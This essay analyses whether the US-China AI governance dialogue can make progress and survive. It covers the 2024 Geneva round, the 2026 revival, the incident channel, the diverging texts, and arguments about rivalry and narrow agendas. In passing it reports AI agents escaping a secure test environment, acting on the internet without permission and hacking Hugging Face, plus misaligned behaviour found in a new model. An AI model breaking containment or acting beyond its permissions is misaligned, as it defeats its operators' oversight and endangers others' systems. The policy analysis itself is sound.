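# Can US-China talks on AI governance last? Feasibility, Taiwan, trade and the outlook to 2028

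## How the US-China AI dialogue began and where it stands

The US-China AI dialogue is a series of official talks in which the two governments discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and both governments are competing for the lead in AI as part of a wider rivalry. Washington uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and Beijing wants those controls lifted. Yet officials and experts on both sides share some fears: that criminals or terrorists will get hold of a powerful model, that software agents will escape their operators' control, and that one side will mistake a malfunction for an attack by the other.

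Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, then not again for more than two years. Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in May 2026. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. They also announced an incident channel, a direct line through which either government would warn the other of a serious AI incident. As of early December 2026, the new dialogue's only confirmed session was one held a few days before the announcement.

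### The Geneva round of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI at a summit in Woodside, California, and their delegations met half a year later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting was a Track 1 dialogue, the diplomatic term for official talks between governments, in which participants speak for their states and can commit them within the limits of their instructions.

The round went badly. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes this to the delegates each side sent. Washington sent technical experts, who wanted to discuss the most extreme AI risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts, who wanted relief from export controls. An American specialist in model testing presumably had no power to relax chip rules, and a Chinese diplomat would have had little to offer on how to test a model for dangerous abilities.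 The main problem was therefore that the two sides never got as far as discussing AI risk together, rather than that they disagreed about it.

A possible bargain lay behind the mismatch. The United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures, an exchange Singer calls "chips for safety". Washington rejected it in 2024, and Singer wants it rejected again. The bargain is an example of linkage, which means making talks on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another.

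Singer is an American analyst, and the Chinese side had its own reservation about an agenda of dangers that Americans had chosen. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who later raised a more general version of this objection. Cai favours exchanges on incident reporting and model testing, but only if they are mutual, and warns that China would not accept a passive place in risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". In that light, sending diplomats to Geneva was less of a blunder, because Beijing may have wanted to settle the terms of the conversation before it joined the technical part.

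Singer and aisafetychina disagree about whether the Geneva talks achieved anything. Singer says they "failed to deliver meaningful progress", while aisafetychina credits them with the two presidents' statement, later in 2024, that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The leaders made that statement half a year after the Geneva round, which had made no progress, and nobody has shown publicly that the delegations there laid the groundwork for it.

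### The lapse, and what ended it

No second round followed. Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump's first year back brought a tariff fight, which the two governments paused that October with a temporary truce in Busan, South Korea. As aisafetychina notes, they held no formal discussion of AI risks during that time. The talks appear to have lapsed because the officials who ran them left and the new administration did not resume them. No crisis over Taiwan or trade had broken them off, although most of the debate about their future assumes a more dramatic end.

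Only Track 2 dialogue remained, meaning unofficial talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. These experts can therefore try out ideas that officials could not voice without instructions, but they cannot make commitments. Singer, for example, convenes such meetings between American and Chinese AI specialists. Some participants also lobby for official, or Track 1, talks. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at the World Economic Forum in Davos for a revival of the Track 1 talks. A month later Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

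Many US-China events fall somewhere between the two tracks and are easily mistaken for sessions of the AI dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes one on 12 November, at which Liu Haixing, the head of the Chinese Communist Party's International Department, met people from US political parties and business. Chinese officials and representatives of think tanks and universities also attended. In October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the co-chair of the Asia Society, a private American body, that the two countries should work out "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Both events give some indication of Beijing's mood, but neither was a negotiation between the two governments.

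By the spring of 2026, advances in AI had given both governments a reason to talk. Singer cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, that had found software security flaws experts had missed for decades, and a warning from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that AI could help attackers strike American banks at scale. Singer expected Chinese models to match those abilities soon. In China, Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the results resembled Anthropic's. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of Beijing's oldest foreign policy think tanks, also cited Mythos when it argued in May that managing such risks had become a global problem. In 2024 it was mainly the Americans who pressed the subject of extreme risk, but by 2026 influential people in both countries were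 worried about Mythos.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to set up a dialogue between governments. Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. But the two sides were already describing different subjects. Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had talked before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more.

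Bessent also said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. In late July the press was still reporting a plan, and according to Asia Times (2026), the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September.

### The New York session

The first session took place in New York on the weekend before that visit, during a round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who led the two sides, discussed AI there, according to 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese state television report. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry also promised to stay in close touch about the follow-up under the same mechanism.

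Unlike in Geneva, the two officials who run the economic relationship are now in charge, rather than model testers or diplomats. They outrank the delegates of 2024 and see each other often. But they also handle tariffs, and the AI talks so far have no separate channel to continue in if the trade talks go wrong.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the session the next day on the American business channel CNBC. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong business report from 信報財經新聞, Bessent and He agreed on a formal mechanism that would include an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent hoped to begin work on protocols to give both sides a shared understanding of the main risks, among which he named runaway agents and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace. Senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. Bessent cited a recent hacking attack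 by runaway AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, and blamed the management of OpenAI, the American company that made the agents.

### What the two governments published in September

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing issued a list of eight points of consensus, which the state news agency Xinhua carried in full in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The two governments issued no joint text. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording on AI. The two versions compare as follows.

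| Subject | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree to establish" it (同意建立) |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | An "exchange", "by November 2026" | A "dialogue" (对话), in November |
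| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Nothing |

The substance matches closely, which suggests that officials had negotiated the sentences on the dialogue and the channel in advance. The differences are small, but a few have consequences.

The oddest point concerns the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake", and has said that all US documents will use "super intelligence" instead. The White House reported that Xi had agreed to the change. The Chinese list contains no such point, and Chinese officials and state media kept using "artificial intelligence" in every later statement. The label itself matters little, but the episode shows that when only one government announces an agreement, the other may not consider it one. The same doubt arose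 again in November.

The more important difference between the Chinese and US accounts is what they say will happen around November. In the Chinese wording, a further dialogue would take place in November, and Xinhua's English bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), refers to the "next round". The White House promised an "exchange" by November, which Yonhap read as a likely reference to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. A conversation between the two leaders would count as an exchange, but it would be a stretch to call it a round of a dialogue.

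The White House included commercial items that Beijing left out, such as China's plan to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and continuing US concern about shortages of rare earths. Beijing included an extension of the trade arrangements the two sides had worked out in Kuala Lumpur, and placed AI seventh of eight points, after drug enforcement and before a pair of pandas for the Atlanta zoo. After the eight points, it added that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. That is a separate project, and the Chinese list does not connect it with the incident channel.

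Neither government named a head of delegation for the AI dialogue, set a timetable beyond November or listed the risks to be discussed, and neither accepted any limit on what its companies or armed forces may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. The lines on AI in both governments' versions omit chip controls, and none of the eight Chinese points mentions Taiwan. Leaving chips out may have made agreement possible, given what happened in Geneva. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough from the summit, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from growing.

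One phrase outside the lines on AI also bears on them. In May, the presidents wanted a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). By September the phrase had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In 环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), a state radio report, Diao Daming of Renmin University in Beijing explains "respect" as respect for each other's social system, development path and core interests. Beijing counts Taiwan among its core interests.

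Three days after the summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun tied the AI dialogue to this formula. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes Guo as calling the exchanges "integral to the vision" of a relationship built on those three principles. Guo also said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide. Guo's words are friendly and set no condition, but if the talks are part of a respectful relationship, Beijing can argue for stopping them whenever it decides that Washington is no longer respectful.

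### Shenzhen, and the session due in November

On 10 November, nine days before the presidents met again, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what to expect. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This agenda looks much like what experts had asked for in May, when Singer proposed starting with test methods and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents. Officials had at least moved towards subjects that specialists in both countries thought workable, though the resemblance does not prove that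 anyone in government took the agenda from these experts.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi also warned the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions. The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue.

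The American statements were looser. Trump told NBC News that the two leaders thought it would be good to have some guardrails on AI, at least at a minimal level. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. Bessent went further on CNBC the next day, describing an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Xi's remark in the Chinese account is broader and does not mention the military, so again one side reported an agreement that the other did not spell out. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would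 work.

Public evidence does not confirm that the dialogue itself met in November. When Bessent listed what the trip had achieved, he credited the two presidents and described no meeting of delegations, and Xinhua reported none. This is some evidence that no meeting took place, because both governments had been quick to publicise the New York session. Bessent was on television within a day, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) appeared on 21 September, the day after the talks. Still, Bessent was in Shenzhen and could have discussed AI with He Lifeng without either of them announcing it. Most likely, the presidents' conversation served as the "exchange" the White House had promised, and the round Beijing had promised either took place quietly or was delayed.

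It is unclear who led the delegations in November. Bessent and He led them in September, and neither government has announced a replacement. It is also unclear whether technical staff have joined the talks, which matters given why the Geneva talks failed.

The next fixed date is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Reuters expects trade to take up that meeting, since the presidents still have to settle the tariff cuts they proposed in September and the future of the trade truce. Neither government has announced a session on AI there. The September texts set no date after November, so any further round depends on a new decision by the two leaders or their deputies.

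### Progress, survival and importance

People who argue about this dialogue are often arguing about different predictions. "The talks will fail" can mean that the delegates will agree on nothing, that one side will walk out over Taiwan, or that the delegates will meet for years and change nothing. Each prediction needs its own evidence.

Feasibility is the chance that official talks make real progress on a given subject, and it differs from subject to subject. The Geneva talks are evidence that discussions of extreme risks make no progress when one delegation has come to discuss chips. They are weak evidence about whether the two sides could exchange testing methods if both wanted to, because they never got that far. The closest thing to a result so far is the agreement to build an incident channel, which appears in two lists but has not been staffed.

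Durability is the chance that the talks continue, or resume soon, after a political shock. The definition includes talks that resume soon because governments often halt talks without meaning to end them. A three-month suspension is very different from two years of silence, but the two look the same on the day the talks stop. The history since 2023 offers little guidance on durability, because the first dialogue lapsed without a shock and the second is too new to have faced a severe one. The second has faced one mild test. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and Xi still received Trump three days later.

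The talks matter if they change what happens outside the meeting room, for example if a company tests a model it would otherwise have released untested, or a government learns in time that a cyberattack was an accident. Talks can be feasible and durable without having such effects. Two governments that ask almost nothing of each other will find it easy to agree and have little reason to walk out, and Trump's "minimal" guardrails without definitions come close to that. If the governments asked for more, such as advance notice of dangerous capabilities or limits on military use, the talks would be more likely to matter, but the two sides would also have more to quarrel about.

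## The case that rivalry will defeat the dialogue

Pessimists about the dialogue think the ordinary incentives of the two governments will keep the talks empty even without a crisis over Taiwan. *Prestige on the Cheap*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode on the May summit, argues that strategic competition makes genuine cooperation impossible, however well the leaders get along. Some American senators and China hawks hold versions of this view, as do many commentators in Chinese state media. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, rejects the conclusion but has written one of the fairer accounts of the hawks' reasons.

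### AI as the prize

Each government wants to build better models before the other does. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, both see AI as critical to the contest for supremacy. On 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen. Liang and Hu (2026), writing in a Chinese state newspaper, report that Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, had already called China's overtaking the United States in AI the "biggest risk", ahead of safety and job losses.

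If the US and China are competing for the lead in AI, each has a reason to hold back its best information in talks and to assume that the other is doing the same. Suppose the two delegations compare how they test a model for the ability to break into computer networks. A useful comparison would cover the tasks the testers set, what they count as success, and perhaps how their best model did. The other side could learn from the results how far ahead or behind it is, and could use the tasks as a training target. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie raised the second problem in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, saying that learning to test for a capability may indirectly help a developer build it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft.

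Sheehan doesn't think this rules out talks about testing. Testers can explain in fairly general terms how they look for a danger without handing over the tests, and the United States would gain if Chinese laboratories tested more. According to figures from the research group Concordia AI, cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results alongside any model in the past year. The host of the ChinaTalk discussion pointed out that a Chinese laboratory nine months behind will have today's American capabilities in nine months, and criminals anywhere might then exploit them.

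*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more hard-nosed reply from former US officials, who say talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That may persuade a hawk in Congress, but it is an awkward argument to make in public because it also gives Beijing a reason to send delegates who know very little. Treating the talks as a source of intelligence seems to rule out frank discussion of what the best models can do. It is a weaker reason to avoid sharing outlines of test methods or explaining what went wrong in an accident that is already public.

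### The Chinese version: safety as containment

Chinese sceptics see the American interest in safety as part of the same rivalry. At the end of August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV and often used to signal official thinking, published terms for the talks. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the United States would first have to prove that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The two sides would then have to agree on how to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The account described American "control" as an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies".

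Two weeks later, Amodei's essay seemed to bear this out. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that he argued the industry must slow itself down, but also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. To a reader in Beijing, Amodei was proposing to slow the race while holding China back. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (*China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

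The anger reflects the principle that a lagging country should not accept limits, because they would keep it behind. Kimmel sees a parallel in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity with the United States rather than negotiating from behind. Beijing may see proposals for a joint pause in training as a covert way to contain China. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) argues more generally that safety dialogues look like delay tactics when one party believes it is falling behind.

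Each side now suspects the other of playing for time. American hawks think China wants drawn-out talks so that nothing changes, while Chinese commentators, according to Asia Times, said in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. A delay can't improve both sides' positions in the same race, so at least one of these suspicions must be mistaken. But neither side can easily find out which, because that would take candour, which the rivalry discourages.

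The Chinese case that American AI policy is meant to contain China is strong on chips, since Washington does justify its export controls by national security. The case is weaker on safety. The Chinese experts consulted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) argue that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse to slow it are both trying to contain China, though Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown within a day. If both policies count as containment, it is hard to see what Washington could do that would count against the theory.

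Beijing's behaviour has also been softer than its commentary. In June the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, argued that competition and cooperation on AI could coexist and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain", the South China Morning Post reported. The New York session went ahead three weeks after Yuyuantantian published its conditions, although Washington had offered no public proof of the kind those conditions required. Either the conditions were a starting point for negotiation, or Beijing did not regard New York as the "substantive" discussion to which they applied. Thorbecke responds to the Chinese fear by proposing a more modest goal. Each side should learn what the other fears and how it is responding, without China having to adopt American rules.

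### Talks as a substitute for action

Hawks also suspect that the talks are useful to both governments whether or not they produce results. According to Kimmel, a dialogue gives an otherwise bad-tempered summit something to list in its outcomes document, makes a government look responsible, and can delay binding rules. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing was unreceptive to AI talks at first but changed its mind after noticing that the world expected the two biggest AI powers to lead and that agreeing had little downside.

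A well-meant suggestion from the Chinese side shows how the talks could delay chip controls. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, advises the governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session. The advice is sensible for making a session go well, but if sessions come every two or three months, one is nearly always approaching, and officials who want tighter controls will keep hearing that this is the wrong moment. Xiao also concedes that Beijing had published no clear agenda or objectives for the dialogue. That fits a government that wants the talks more than their results. It also fits Sheehan's reading, from before the alarm over Mythos, that China's leadership had put AI safety on the agenda without deciding what it thought.

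In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Jeffrey Prescott (2026), also of Carnegie, makes much the same charge against Washington. He wants an understanding with China, and objects that the two leaders and the AI industry "collectively chose ceremony over action" in September. Technology executives dined with Xi at the White House the same week their companies disclosed how poorly they controlled their products. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of a secure test environment and acted on the internet without permission. Anthropic had found misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its developers did not intend, in its newest model at least 1.5 per cent of the time.

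Trump's remarks that month support Prescott. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president", as Chitwood (2026) reported on 14 September in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. Eight days later, at the United Nations General Assembly, he compared worries about AI safety to "hoaxes" such as climate change and promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in". On the day of the White House summit, he posted that AI should stay "exactly where it is" and added that China agreed. Xi, by contrast, spoke publicly that day of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), though his statement contained no commitments either.

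Prescott is equally skeptical of the incident channel, which may be no more than an agreement between Bessent and the vice premier to take each other's calls. Prescott cites a WIRED report that the plan had neither Trump's approval nor explicit Chinese consent. The doubt about Chinese consent looks weaker now, because the list Beijing published at the end of the visit names the channel.

Talks entered with mixed motives may still produce something useful, though. Officials who want to do real work need permission, and Kimmel argues that even a general statement by the two presidents gives them "top-cover". A working group could then begin with easy exchanges of information and move on to harder technical matters. The case for stalling also depends on inaction doing little harm, which becomes less true with each AI agent that escapes. Xiao points out that an open-source model from the Chinese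 company Z.ai helped to contain an agent from the American company OpenAI that had got into Hugging Face's systems.

If the two governments gain from talking and lose nothing by it, they have little reason to stop. The dialogue should then last for years and achieve nothing, so anyone who expects it to collapse needs a different argument.

### Shared words, different dangers

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", and the two governments can agree to pursue it while wanting different things. Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American safety researcher may take this to mean AI that does what its operators intend. Kimmel warns that in Chinese policy such terms can also mean protecting domestic technology and national security against foreign threats, as they have in cybersecurity. An agreement to keep AI controllable would then let each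 side decide for itself who should control AI and whom to guard against.

The best evidence for this worry comes from the rules Chinese companies follow. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, examined standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month and check their models against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity, head the list. One set of sample questions treats Taiwan's democratisation as undermining that unity. When the project's researchers asked a model from Zhipu AI about this, its answer was that Taiwan had no such process. Zhipu AI regularly attends international safety meetings. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the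 standards. Western analysts had welcomed that pledge as a sign of convergence.

The two sides may also fear different actors. Bessent repeatedly cites non-state actors, such as terrorists with a powerful model. Sheehan suggested on ChinaTalk that Chinese officials worry less about foreign terrorists and more about the United States. Gewirtz called this "a bad take" because the Party plans obsessively for the worst, but that objection doesn't refute Sheehan's narrower claim, since a government can feel besieged without worrying mainly about terrorists. If Sheehan is right, the delegations could read "misuse" in a joint text differently, with the Americans thinking of bomb-makers and the Chinese thinking of American intelligence agencies.

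Chinese usage is changing, however. Sheehan found that the 2025 edition of China's AI safety governance framework gave more space to misuse and loss of control than the thin 2024 version. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a third edition, published this year. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that warns of human extinction from AI. Thorbecke reports that Concordia's annual review describes a shift in concern from what AI systems can say to what they can do. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July, the chair's statement called for cooperation against terrorists and transnational criminals who abuse AI, which is close to Bessent's list. The political tests remain, and a Chinese model may have to pass those as well as tests for dangers like these.

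Negotiators can also work around the problem by basing agreements on specific events rather than broad descriptions. For example, a commitment to tell the other side within a day if one of your AI agents has got into its networks needs some definitions, but no common theory of safety. Xiao proposed in May that the two sides hold a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, according to aisafetychina, which would be dull but useful work for junior officials. The differences in meaning do most damage to broad declarations, which leaders' summits produce most readily.

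### Two leaders and very few staff

The last premise is that few official channels remain below the two leaders to do that work. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability*, describes the relationship as "principal to principal" and judges that its effectiveness is limited by each leader's political strength at home. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, the first Trump administration cut the official dialogues of the Obama years to fewer than five, and Biden kept to roughly that number. In Sinica's *ACF Voices on the Trump-Xi Beijing Summit*, a collection of American scholars' reactions to the May meeting, one contributor observes that Treasury and other economic officials had run the diplomacy almost alone. Another, David Lampton of Johns Hopkins University, adds that a distracted Washington skipped the careful planning that usually precedes such a summit.

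Bloomberg reported that in July Chinese officials were still asking what the agenda would be, partly so they could decide whom to send. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand frontier models work in companies and universities, while those who can commit the state work in government. The treasury secretary and vice premier running the dialogue have the authority, but neither can be expected to know how to tell a runaway AI agent from a deliberate intrusion.

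American law doesn't fill the gap either. Prescott notes that the administration imposed dramatic restrictions on the release of Anthropic's Fable model this summer and soon lifted them. A government that changes its rules this quickly will struggle to make Beijing promises about how American companies will behave next year. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson has said AI companies can regulate themselves.

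Defenders of the arrangement can fairly say that leaders are the right place to start. On a subject this sensitive, mid-level officials in either capital will offer little without political backing from above, and Bessent and He can quickly settle matters that a committee would take months to refer upwards. The two governments also agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, so they can build institutions when they want to. The talks have some support outside the president's circle, which might help them outlive this administration. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that he backed them, and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them.

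Still, these are reasons to think the gap could close, not evidence that it has. The Biden-era talks lapsed when the people who ran them left, as we would expect if this premise were right. Of the pessimists' arguments, this is the hardest to answer on present evidence, though the problem it describes is probably the easiest to fix. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and letting the arrangement become more formal over time. The two governments could name these contacts without making concessions on chips or agreeing on what safety means.

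## The case that narrow talks can outlast political shocks

People who expect the dialogue to last argue that some uses of AI threaten both countries, whoever built the model. Neither government can contain those uses alone, because it has no control over models that companies build or run in the other country. If the talks deal only with these dangers, a quarrel about something else leaves the dangers in place, and each side still has a reason to return once the quarrel cools. People who hold this view accept much of what the pessimists say about the rivalry. They don't expect the two governments to trust each other, and most of them think a grand bargain is out of reach.

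The argument allows for suspensions of the talks but predicts that they will be fairly short. It also depends on an agenda narrow enough that both governments can take part without giving up anything they are competing for.

### What Mythos changed

In 2024 Beijing did not accept that the dangers were shared. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report, cites four people who attended the Geneva talks and said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the newspaper that Xi and Wang Yi had privately accepted the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. Washington then lost interest too. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found its view of AI "far more laissez-faire".

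Anthropic's Mythos model upset both positions in the spring of 2026. Its ability to find software flaws put banks, hospitals and government databases at risk. After meeting the heads of America's largest banks, Bessent was worried enough to advise internally that the government should review future models before release. Silicon Valley protested, and the White House assured companies that any review would be voluntary. Yet Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes that by July the government was regulating powerful AI in a way it had earlier indicated it would not. In June, an American export directive had cut off the European Union's access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it.

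American officials told The Times that the alarm over Mythos had also prompted quiet discussions with Beijing about an emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in the same report that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Trump's dismissive remarks in September suggest that Mythos made a stronger impression on the Treasury than on the president.

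In China the alarm was quieter. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials feared Mythos, a closed American model they could not obtain, might become an offensive weapon. By September they were voicing this fear in public. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that put critical infrastructure at risk. A day later China's internet regulator published the new edition of its AI governance framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk. A small team in California had also recently announced that it had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program, that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, an app that much of daily life in China depends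 on.

Chinese laboratories had also started to act. Shanghai AI Lab built tests for extreme risks, which took money and skilled people that a laboratory would be unlikely to spend on a danger it thought imaginary. Singer relies on these tests when he writes that the recognition of extreme risks is "no longer one-sided". But they are the work of one prominent institution, and the regulator's framework is guidance rather than law. In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP report, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says he thinks Beijing still sees AI as something like electricity or the car, useful and manageable through regulation. He adds that recent incidents have made its dangers a higher priority.

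Alarm can also speed up the race. *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and concluded that China needed its own. By the end of June, a Chinese model rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities (Mallett, 2026, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*), and the American government became worried too. Both governments responded to Mythos by talking to each other and building faster.

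### Keeping to extreme risks

Singer made the fullest American case for a narrow dialogue on the eve of the May summit. He rules out both the chip bargain and a general détente in AI, which he considers neither realistic nor desirable. He would limit talks to the small set of misuses that "neither government can contain alone". He would start with testing methods, which he compares to crash tests for cars, although a model, unlike a car, keeps changing after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault before release.

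Singer also says that testers on each side should withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model, and any specialist knowledge, such as biology, that they feed into it. American officials would prepare with the companies that build the models, partly to avoid giving away secrets by accident. These limits answer some of the hawks' fears about leaks. They also make the talks easier to resume after relations sour, since a government that has shared nothing valuable has less to regret.

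Chinese supporters of narrow talks want limits for a different reason. Cai Cuihong, who insists on reciprocity, also wants a bounded scope. According to aisafetychina, she warns that AI security must not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. A narrow agenda would protect both American secrets and Chinese industry, which gives the two sides a decent basis for agreeing on one.

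In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao (2026) of Tsinghua University starts instead with the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sun proposes bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and perhaps applying the principle to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect. Chinese and American experts could also break nuclear operations and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks AI adds at each one, and look for red lines both sides could accept. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and advises against rushing into substantive military talks while trust is so low.

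Outside the military field, Sun proposes that the two governments develop a common way to classify AI risks and think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". Sun's long list of other subjects includes unemployment, disaster forecasting, smart farming and the digitalisation of schools. More subjects would give more officials a stake in the dialogue, but the shared-danger argument gives neither government a reason to return for talks on smart farming. If Beijing or Washington wanted to signal displeasure without giving up much, it would cancel those sessions.

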